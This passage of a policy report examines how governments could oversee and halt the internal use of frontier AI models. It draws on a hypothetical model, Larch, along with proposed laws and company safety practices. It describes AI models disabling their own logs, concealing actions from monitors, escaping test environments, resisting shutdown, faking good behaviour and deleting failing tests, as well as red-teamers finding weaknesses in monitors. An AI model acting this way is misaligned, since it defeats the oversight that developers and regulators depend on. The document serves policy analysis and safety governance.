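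A more basic gap is the lack of a detailed list of requirements. Aircraft rules are extremely precise. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet on take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. *Certified Safe* does not attempt an equivalent list for AI, and says that a sufficient one would probably be longer than the report itself. Without such a list, the board would have to rely heavily on judgement, which would make approval slower and harder to predict.

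Enforcement is also harder inside a company. *Certified Safe* gives secret internal use as an example of how a developer might evade the system. Customers and journalists notice a public launch, but they would not notice 200 employees switching to Larch. They have a better chance of noticing the enormous spending on a training run. Approval before training is therefore easier to enforce than approval before internal use, although it comes when officials know least about what the model will be able to do.

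### What other dangerous industries require

Stix and colleagues looked at how US law treats seven kinds of hazardous product before they reach the market, and examined three of them closely.

The rules on new pesticides are the simplest. A manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it field-tests an unregistered pesticide. The application must include earlier results on toxicity and harm to nearby plants and animals, and the EPA can refuse the permit if those results are inadequate.

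The rules for new chemicals get stricter as their use widens. A company that makes a small quantity purely for research does not need permission, but it must assess the health risks itself, using information such as known bad reactions, and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance. To try the chemical out with a few customers, it must persuade the EPA that this poses no unreasonable risk, and state the largest amount it will make and the largest number of people it will expose. The research rule is close to California's treatment of internal use, except that it requires the company to assess the risks.

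The strictest of the three regimes covers dangerous biological agents such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A university, company or government laboratory may not possess a listed agent until the Department of Health and Human Services has registered the laboratory, even if it never intends to sell anything. The laboratory must submit plans for biosafety, incident response and security, and the security plan must cover its buildings, inventory and computer systems. The attorney general checks the applicants for security risks. Anderljung and colleagues add that inspectors visit registered laboratories and that the government keeps a database of who holds the agents.

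This is a good template for protecting weights. A thief can grow more bacteria from a stolen sample, just as a thief can copy a stolen model, so possessing either is dangerous in itself. An authority could register Larch's developer after checking its security, staff and emergency plans, without having to understand everything Larch can do.

The comparison is much less helpful for deciding how the company may use Larch. Officials put an agent on the list because they already know it is dangerous, but somebody has to test a new AI model to discover its dangers, and may miss some. A laboratory can also keep an agent in a sealed room while scientists study it, but a company gets little value from a coding model that cannot work on its code. Finally, anthrax bacteria play no part in planning the laboratory's experiments or keeping it secure, whereas Larch may be writing the software that monitors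 other models. A failure could then disable one of the safeguards on which the registration depended.

Stix and colleagues chose cases in which a government already oversees products before their release. Their comparison therefore shows that governments can exercise such control, but not that they usually do. Advocates of mandatory approval can use the comparison, but Stix and colleagues did not call for mandatory approval themselves. They addressed their recommendations to AI companies, including a board inside each company to oversee internal deployment. They attributed this focus to the narrow scope of their work and left open whether governments should intervene.

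### What would count as a new use

Because internal models keep changing, an authority would have to decide whether to grant approval by model, by level of capability or by company. The choice would matter a great deal for Larch.

| What the authority approves | What triggers a decision | What happens when Larch gets access to the training code in week eight |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | A new training run above a computing threshold | The company needs a new decision only if the original permission limited Larch's access |
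| Each capability level | Evidence that a model has crossed a set line | The company can go ahead if Larch's measured abilities are still at the approved level |
| Each company | The company starts frontier development | The company can go ahead if it meets the general conditions of its licence |

Approving each model gives the authority something definite to test, but continual updates soon change it. Under *Certified Safe*, an applicant that changes its model during the review has to repeat a large sample of the tests. If the authority required this after every internal update, Larch's developer might never finish testing. If it ignored the updates, the approval would soon apply only to an outdated version of the model.

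A capability trigger avoids some of this, because small updates do not matter until they add up to something dangerous. OpenAI already uses such a trigger internally. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's 30-minute monitoring rule covered reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its newer model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI acted before it had proof, whereas a law that required a confirmed result would have let the use continue in the meantime. But a law that required only suspicion would have to specify whose suspicion counts, and the developer usually sees the evidence first.

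A company licence suits continual change best. Anderljung and colleagues mention this option in a footnote, and the registration of biological laboratories works similarly. But the authority approves the company's general competence without reviewing the particular decision that may go wrong. Withdrawing the licence would also stop all the company's frontier work, so officials might hesitate to do it over a single bad decision and would need smaller penalties too.

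None of these options specifies when testing becomes real use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws a workable line between research and internal deployment. During research, staff train, test and use a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for practical work, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. By that definition, Larch's thirty testers are doing research as long as they stay in the sandbox, and internal deployment begins with the 200 researchers in week three.

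A legislature could copy that line, but it would not cover week eight, when Larch is already in practical use and gets more freedom. The law would need a short list of changes in access that require a new decision, such as a connection to the live internet or permission to alter another model's training. Combined with a company licence for security, this looks more practical than approving every version of every model. It would still depend on the company to admit making one of these changes.

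### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI came close to endorsing prior approval, at least in form, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" and that, ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says they can also inform decisions about internal deployment. The usual method is to break a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Larch's developer might claim that 200 researchers can safely use the model to write code. It could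 support this with two smaller claims, that Larch cannot escape its computing environment and that monitors would catch it trying. Attempts by expert hackers to break the environment would provide evidence for the first, and trials with planted misbehaviour would provide evidence for the second. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step, which is much harder with a general assurance that the model is safe.

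OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the reporter 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how they are reviewed. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the training stops automatically.

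This is a fairly complete approval system inside one company, but the argument from incentives requires a decision-maker who does not work for the developer, and the system lacks one. No government reviewer is mentioned. In November OpenAI said that a committee of its foundation's board might oversee such decisions. That would put some distance between the decision-maker and the training team, but the committee still belongs to the same organisation.

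OpenAI can also change these arrangements whenever it likes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applied its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. The reviews the company described in November go further, but California probably cannot fine it for skipping one unless OpenAI writes them into its framework.

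On 1 December 2026, ai-today.org published an AI-assisted summary of a newer proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In it, OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggested a common measure of progress that combines perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with other tests.

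Such a rule goes further than a check before public release because it would restrict development before a model had any customers. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie or how a developer would pass the check. In June it had ruled out a government veto over releases. The company now accepts that some work should wait until a case for its safety has been made and reviewed, but it has not yet proposed that a government decide when that work can go ahead.

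## The case for reporting backed by a power to stop internal use

In 2026, several advocacy groups and members of Congress favoured a compromise between California's filing duty and a licence. A developer could start using a model such as Larch, the invented example, without asking permission, but officials could make the developer stop. Supporters begin by criticising the state laws. They argue that a report lowers risk only if somebody reads it, knows enough to judge it and can act on it, and that California's arrangement is weak in all three respects.

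### What happens to an alarming filing in California

Suppose the developer reports in its next risk summary that Larch twice switched off the logging of its own work and can still edit the code that will train its successor. The summary goes to the science adviser at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Transformer imagined a much more far-fetched filing, in which an unreleased model is using robot dogs to force staff to make bioweapons. Even then, Transformer concluded, the adviser could only email the attorney general, and Governor Newsom could not compel the company to act.

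The adviser has only the summary, and judging models is getting harder. As models grow more powerful, people understand less about why the models act as they do, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants audits for all frontier developers (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

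If the adviser did raise the alarm, the attorney general would have somewhat more power than Transformer suggests. California's general law on investigations lets state departments subpoena records when they suspect a violation, so the attorney general could demand Larch's logs. If the developer's safety framework promised continuous logging, the gaps would be evidence that the company broke its own plan, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The attorney general could also try the state's unfair competition law, under which a court can order a business to stop an unlawful practice. That attempt could fail, because SB 53 itself provides only for fines and the company would argue that the legislature left out court orders on purpose.

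As a last resort, the governor could also use the California Emergency Services Act, which lets a governor proclaim an emergency when people or property are in extreme peril and then issue orders with the force of law. Newsom used it to close businesses in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. A governor who believed that Larch was about to help someone release a pathogen could probably order the developer to shut it down and defend the order in court afterwards. Transformer's claim is therefore too strong for an emergency, but two gaps in a log would almost certainly not count as one.

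So the state has the most power over a company that lies or breaks its promises. Suppose instead that Larch's developer never promised continuous logs, reports the gaps honestly and leaves Larch's access to the training code unchanged. A stop power is meant for this case, in which the developer has broken no rule in SB 53, there is no visible disaster, and no state official has clear power to make it remove that access.

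### Three complaints that need different remedies

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project criticizes the lack of a minimum standard. He thinks the confidentiality of California's summaries makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't know what companies write in them. A minimum standard would give the science adviser something to compare Larch's logging with. On its own, though, it would usually lead to a fine after a violation, and Larch could keep working in the meantime.

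Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, emphasises investigation more. Arnold wrote in July that the break-in at Hugging Face seemed to fall below the reporting threshold in all three states. A month later, Arnold called voluntary reports insufficient in a statement that LawAI (2026) published after an event on AI agents escaping their test environments. Arnold asked for mandatory incident reports with the ability to investigate serious cases, a better view of internal use, and "well-defined government response capabilities", but did not say whether those capabilities should include an order to halt.

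*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, urged the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. A week later, Toh (2026) wrote in the centre's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. That argument concerns the scope of regulation and is as compatible with a minimum standard as with a power to stop internal use. Congressional committees can already subpoena documents and witnesses, but they cannot order a company to switch off a model.

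Two members of the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, called most plainly for a power to halt AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, quotes him as saying that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

A power to halt is the strongest of these remedies but the least useful by itself. An official who could stop Larch but had only a short summary to go on would have to guess whether Larch had deceived its developer. With the power to investigate, the official could find out. A minimum standard would let the official say what the company did wrong without proving that a catastrophe was near.

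### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) combines all three remedies in one federal system. It would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The state laws apply their heavier duties based on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing can escape them, but ARI's spending test would cover it. The blueprint also defines deployment to include internal use, so its standards would apply to Larch while only staff had access.

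Each developer's safety framework would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns by foreign states;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough, which results would make it respond, and when it would tell the government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these answers and raise them in later reviews. It could replace an outdated technical rule but could not accept a lower margin of safety.

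The regulator would learn what is feasible partly from the developers. If one company showed that it could log everything its internal models do, the regulator could require the same of its rivals at the next review. This approach is sensible, although it gives companies a mild reason to keep quiet about a costly safeguard.

Federal examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and, unlike Illinois's auditors, whether the framework is adequate. ARI models the examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest US banks, so some examiners could already know Larch's developer well when a worrying report arrived. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt a special examination. Private verifiers might later take over some compliance checks, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. Developers would pay the verifiers through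 a fund that the regulator controls.

All this depends on hiring people who can examine a frontier model. ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before expertise, and suggests using a national laboratory's special pay rules. That may be optimistic. In a report on Germany's planned AI security institute, LawAI cites an industry survey in which pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45% since 2023, and ordinary public salaries fell far short of what frontier AI experts earn.

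#### Filings on automated AI research

Automated AI research would get its own reporting system, for which ARI gives three reasons. First, faster research could speed up every other danger and move faster than the regulator's review cycle. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so the regulator will have less to observe if it waits. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate sharply or stall, and evidence from inside the companies could help settle the question.

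The reporting would follow the system that requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to file quarterly accounts and promptly announce major events between filings. Every quarter, Larch's developer would report how much of its computing power went to autonomous work in each area of research and what share of the results a person had checked. The company's own estimates, such as how many researchers' work its models were doing, could only supplement these figures, because an examiner can audit computing records much more easily than an estimate of labour saved.

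The developer would also report whether human oversight was still meaningful. The test is whether people can and do step in before a model's output enters other research, and whether that output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to check each action. It also covers whether supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and whether the review rules keep people in control of autonomous decisions. Oversight by two hundred researchers who approve thousands of Larch's code changes a day by clicking a button would probably fail this test.

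The developer would have four business days to file again after discovering a material change in automation. If Larch took over much of the work on its successor in week eight, the regulator would hear about it days later, while California might not hear until week thirteen. But the deadline only helps if somebody notices a change. If Larch's share of the work rose by two percentage points a week, the developer might never feel obliged to file. The quarterly figures would show this gradual change, though more slowly.

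These filings would be confidential, except for public summaries of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish combined findings across companies. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI framework for such disclosures in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

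#### The 72-hour order

The blueprint would let senior officials in offices named by statute halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. They could also order a narrower measure, such as cutting Larch off from the training code. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast schedule, but it would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

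Larch's missing logs might not meet that test, and ARI hopes officials will rarely need to try. It mainly proposes that developers write the conditions for stopping into their frameworks in advance. The developer's framework might require, for example, that Larch lose access to the training code whenever its logs fail. The company would then have to follow its own rule, and an examiner could compare the time the logs failed with the time Larch lost access.

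ARI's blueprint goes further than the emergency power in one sentence, which says that if the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, further development or deployment should halt until the parties resolve it. An examiner who doubted the monitoring of Larch could perhaps stop its use on that basis, without evidence of imminent harm. That would put the burden on the developer and come close to requiring approval for any contested use. The blueprint does not specify who could declare a dispute or how long one could last, and Congress would have to settle both before this could work as law.

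### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to disable their own systems and to obey orders from the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft on Lieu's website, would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving services to an earlier version. Its guidance on carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary, so the bill sets almost no minimum standard for how a company uses its models beyond the ability to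 stop them.

#### When the government could order a halt

The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
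- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident, because only the category for deaths and damage requires anyone to have been harmed. The bill's examples of lost control include a model subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Larch's tampering with its logs would probably qualify, if the bill covered Larch.

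The company would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could subpoena documents and testimony. After issuing an order, it would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Any order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators to study. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions.

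Brad Carson, ARI's president, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the draft is narrower. It mentions credible risk only when describing the graduated controls that companies might have to build, and an emergency order requires an incident. Concealment counts as an incident, so the government could act before anyone was hurt, but it could not halt Larch merely because tests showed that it could design a pathogen.

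#### Whether it reaches internal use

The bill covers systems, public or private, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. But it covers only companies that operate "such technology", offer it to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

On a strict reading, the bill covers a model only if it meets every test, and a model that only staff use never could. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill this way. But a model launched this year earned nothing last year, so this reading would also exempt the newest and most capable products for months, which the sponsors can hardly have wanted.

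A broader reading avoids this. A company that earns enough from its existing models would count as covered, and would then have to be able to shut down any qualifying system it has, including Larch. The draft's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives this reading some support. The department could also revise both definitions by rule every year. But Lieu's office described the bill as a response to *deployed* models that go rogue, so a company could reasonably argue that the shutdown requirement does not cover Larch.

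Testing creates a separate problem, since incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Without an exclusion, the best tests would produce the most incidents, and companies might test less. But if Larch broke out of its test environment during the first two weeks and entered another company's servers, the developer could say that the whole episode was part of a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that another company's server is not one. That reply might fail, because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

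The drafting dates may explain the mismatch. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, and the sponsors introduced the bill two days later. The drafters presumably settled on the testing exclusion before they knew about a case that showed its weakness.

#### Its prospects

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he should have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce it. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which could set the minimum standard this one lacks.

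His office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. That is weak evidence of whether they would support halting a particular company's research. The Associated Press expected even the new Democratic majority to struggle to pass AI rules, because legislation moves slowly and President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, is the more direct route to a power to stop internal use because it explicitly names internal use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The proposals differ most in what officials would have to show.

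| Text | Minimum standard | Power to investigate | Power to halt internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None beyond the developer's own framework | None in the act; the attorney general can use general subpoena powers | None in the act |
| ARI blueprint | Federal standards that tighten over time | Standing government examiners | Yes, for present or imminent severe harm; lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
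| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to slow or shut down a model | Subpoenas and inspections | Only after an incident; unclear for models that nobody outside can use |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | Licensed outside assessors | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk; provisional orders last about 45 days, final ones up to 90 and renewable |

### Would companies report less?

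A developer has a reason to write a vaguer report if it knows an honest one could get its research shut down. It may describe Larch's missing logs frankly to an office that can only file the report, but much more carefully to one that can send inspectors the next morning.

LawAI describes a similar worry in Germany, where the government plans an AI security institute that draws on two existing agencies with enforcement powers. Companies might refuse to give the institute voluntary access if those agencies could use what it learned to start a case against them. LawAI suggests that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. That may work for research, but it would not work for a stop power, because a regulator would need to know whose model Larch is to halt its use.

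ARI's blueprint would not penalise developers for a truthful disclosure alone, and it protects companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. These protections are weaker than they seem, because a halt is not formally a penalty, yet losing three days of work on the next model could cost a frontier developer far more than a fine. A more convincing safeguard is that ARI would not rely so heavily on candour. Examiners could compare a filing with the computing records, and a developer that knowingly lied or failed to keep those records would face penalties.

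The Kill Switch Act relies more on financial penalties. If a company hid an incident for a hundred days after the report was due, it could owe $200 million, which is 200 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. The department would consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting the amount, and the bill exempts what companies submit from public records laws. These terms encourage a company to report promptly once it accepts that an incident has occurred, but they do much less if it can plausibly call the incident a test.

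Any system in which reports have consequences seems bound to discourage some candid reporting. This objection is stronger against a system that relies on the developer's own account than against one with inspectors, which is another reason to create the power to investigate first.

### Would an order come in time?

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, much faster than any government proposal requires. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company has 15 days to report, and the department must then consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before it issues an order. ARI's blueprint gives developers four business days to report changes in automated research, but for safety incidents it requires only that they report promptly.

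Only the developer can act within minutes of an incident, so a power to stop internal use will mostly be useful in the days afterwards. It can keep Larch switched off while investigators work, even if the company wants to use it to meet a deadline. It can also force a halt when managers know about a problem and have decided to accept it, as in the case of the candid developer in California.

Both proposals try to speed up the company's own response. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to build and maintain the controls before it needs them, while ARI would require it to decide in advance what should trigger them. ARI's requirement is probably more valuable, because a company that can shut Larch down may still spend a week arguing about whether it should.

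### Could officials abuse the power?

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns against giving the executive broad, largely unchecked power over AI companies. It notes that the administration had already imposed export controls on a leading developer with little explanation, and that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably do so again to a company that did not cooperate. A future administration might use similar powers to punish a company whose models it considered "too woke".

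This worry is greater for internal use because an order against an unreleased model could stay secret, especially if the evidence was confidential. When the government blocks a product, customers notice and the company can complain in public. Officials might also get a favour from a developer just by threatening an order.

But Cato's examples come from a government acting without a law written for the purpose. Lieu's office cited the same episode in support of its bill, arguing that the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. Without a stop power, officials would be left to improvise, so the useful question is how tightly a statute would bind them.

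In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability, from a system that depends on officials' discretion. She was writing about reviews before release, but the distinction also offers a way to judge a power to stop internal use. Export rules have long published the technical limits that trigger a review while keeping the government's test methods secret, and she thinks AI rules could do the same.

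ARI's blueprint does fairly well by that measure. It specifies who may issue an order, requires substantial evidence, and requires the government to go to court within three days. But its rule on disputed safeguards has no such limits.

The Kill Switch Act does less well. It requires a report to Congress after each order, and a company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours or take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order stays in force during reconsideration, a request counts as refused if the department doesn't answer within five days, and the order has no expiry date. The definition of lost control is also very broad. A coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend, and models do such things often enough that officials could find an incident at almost any company they wanted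 to stop. The response must be proportionate, which would limit what officials could order, but a company might have to comply for months before a court decided whether they had gone too far.

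## Whether reports can show a regulator the risk

An official with the power to halt the hypothetical model Larch still has to find out that something is wrong with it. Under the three state laws, officials would learn this mainly from the developer's own filings. A filing can reveal a danger only if it contains the relevant facts, arrives while officials can still act, is accurate, and reaches someone who understands it. California's law guarantees none of these conditions, though some of these gaps are much easier to fix than others.

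### What a useful report would contain

California lets the developer decide what a risk summary contains. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a template that focuses on two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals a model. For each danger, the developer would assess whether the model or person could do the harm (means), is inclined to (motive) and could do it undetected (opportunity).

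For the risk from Larch's own behaviour, evidence on means would include its scores on research and coding tests, the share of real tasks in the company's codebase that it can complete, and whether people can read its reasoning. Evidence on motive would come partly from "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Evidence on opportunity would cover Larch's permissions, how much of its code enters production without human review, and the fraction of known bad behaviours that monitors catch. For the risk from insiders, the developer would report how much more Larch helps with weapons than public models do, how it vets staff, and how many people can use the helpful-only version.

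The template also includes a log of misbehaviour during ordinary use, with a deliberately low threshold for inclusion. Larch's two logging failures would meet that threshold. Under the state laws, the developer has to report them as an incident only if it decides they were deceptive and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

The argument that Larch is too weak to do harm fails as models improve. The argument that monitors would catch it is convincing only while skilled testers keep trying and failing to evade them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access will have both means and opportunity. But motive is also the hardest to measure, since models sometimes fake good behaviour. In a few years, even an excellent report may therefore depend on the least reliable evidence, whatever the disclosure rules require.

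The developer would only have to show that using Larch adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, not that Larch is harmless. This standard is practical, but its baseline rises if rivals release more dangerous models every year. A developer can then keep reporting the same small difference while the total danger grows.

Charnock and colleagues sort disclosures into four categories and look more closely at the burden each would place on the developer. The last column of the table gives examples they cite from 2026.

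| Category | What the developer would disclose | Cost of disclosure | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on research tests; share of internal computing they use | Reveals strategy and new training runs; may push rivals to speed up; some tests are expensive to run | Anthropic gave test results for Mythos before release and reported that staff were four times as productive with it on average |
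| Usage | Tasks; how long models work unsupervised; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods and new uses; high autonomy may attract criticism | OpenAI described using Codex to debug a training run; Anthropic said staff used Mythos widely late in its development |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Could show an attacker or a misaligned model where the gaps are; may embarrass the company | OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents |
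| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | May expose poor processes, or discourage the company from looking for them | Anthropic described a 24-hour alignment check before wide internal use of Mythos; OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns |

The published examples show that companies can disclose something in every category without obvious harm. But the examples are mostly descriptive, and a regulator needs figures it can compare from quarter to quarter.

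Charnock and colleagues pick four disclosures that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden. A company would report which behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safety mitigations it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews and how. An official would learn the most about Larch from the last disclosure after week eight, when Larch can edit its successor's training code. None of the published examples in the table includes the proportion of changes reviewed.

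Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 ran to more than 100 pages, but METR (2026) found that its section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York require only summaries, without the underlying evaluation data. An official who received such a summary might have seen Anthropic's conclusion but not the survey behind it.

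### Six weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. If a developer files every 13 weeks, the chance that a filing date falls within a given six-week period is 6/13, so California would hear of such a model before the public about 46% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the developer keeps to a fixed schedule, that a new model is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, and that each summary covers everything up to the day of filing and mentions the model. Some of these assumptions are generous. If a summary takes two weeks to prepare and leaves out events from those weeks, the chance falls to 4/13, or 31%. A company that introduced its models just after each filing date could reduce the chance to zero.

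The length of the secret period matters just as much. If a model is used in secret for three weeks, the chance that a quarterly filing falls due in that time is 23%. A filing is certain to fall due if the period lasts 13 weeks or more, so quarterly filings would have covered the six months in which OpenAI used GPT-4 internally. On average, the office would receive the first filing six and a half weeks after a model enters use, which for a model like Mythos would be a few days after the public announcement.

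The filing date determines whether a report would have covered Mythos before its announcement. A developer that filed at the end of March would have done so a week before the announcement, while one that filed at the end of April would have done so three weeks after it. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic filed, because the summaries are confidential.

Anthropic continued to use Mythos internally after the announcement and initially offered it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A later filing could still have helped manage the risk, but it would not have helped with a theft or an escape in the first weeks.

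A notice triggered by an event would remove the element of chance. Suppose the law gave developers 14 days to report that a substantially more capable model had entered internal use. California would have known about Mythos by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, whatever the filing schedule. With a 72-hour deadline, like New York's for incidents, it would have known by 27 February. The notice could be very short, so this is probably the easiest improvement to make.

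Anthropic's 24-hour check before wide internal use offers a suitable starting point for reporting, though the usual objection is that internal use has no clear one. A law could tie the notice to a review of that kind. It is harder to decide when gradual changes should trigger a report. Charnock and colleagues would require one after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have companies report new uses on sensitive tasks, even when the company believes its earlier safety argument covers them. Under that rule, Larch's access to the training code would be reportable in week eight, before the summary in week thirteen. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies might be tempted to rush their reports if triggers are frequent. Delaney and colleagues would keep the quarterly report as a backstop, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

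Incident reports do little to fill the gap, because most are due only after harm occurs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a developer may see its model help with a weapon, or see the weights leave its servers, but never see the damage, which happens elsewhere. The paper argues for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

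### Checking whether the report is true

SB 53 has no systematic way to verify what companies file. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports may be hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their public frameworks create a record that regulators can later use against them.

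That may well deter outright lies, but it does not prevent honest mistakes, and outside testers have found gaps that a company's own staff missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October METR published a similar result from OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks. Before these tests, even a good-faith report from either company would probably have overstated how well its monitoring worked.

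#### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a company's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators look at how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models remain aligned throughout development. The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

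Existing assessments are much more limited. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in, and they could not query the model involved. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

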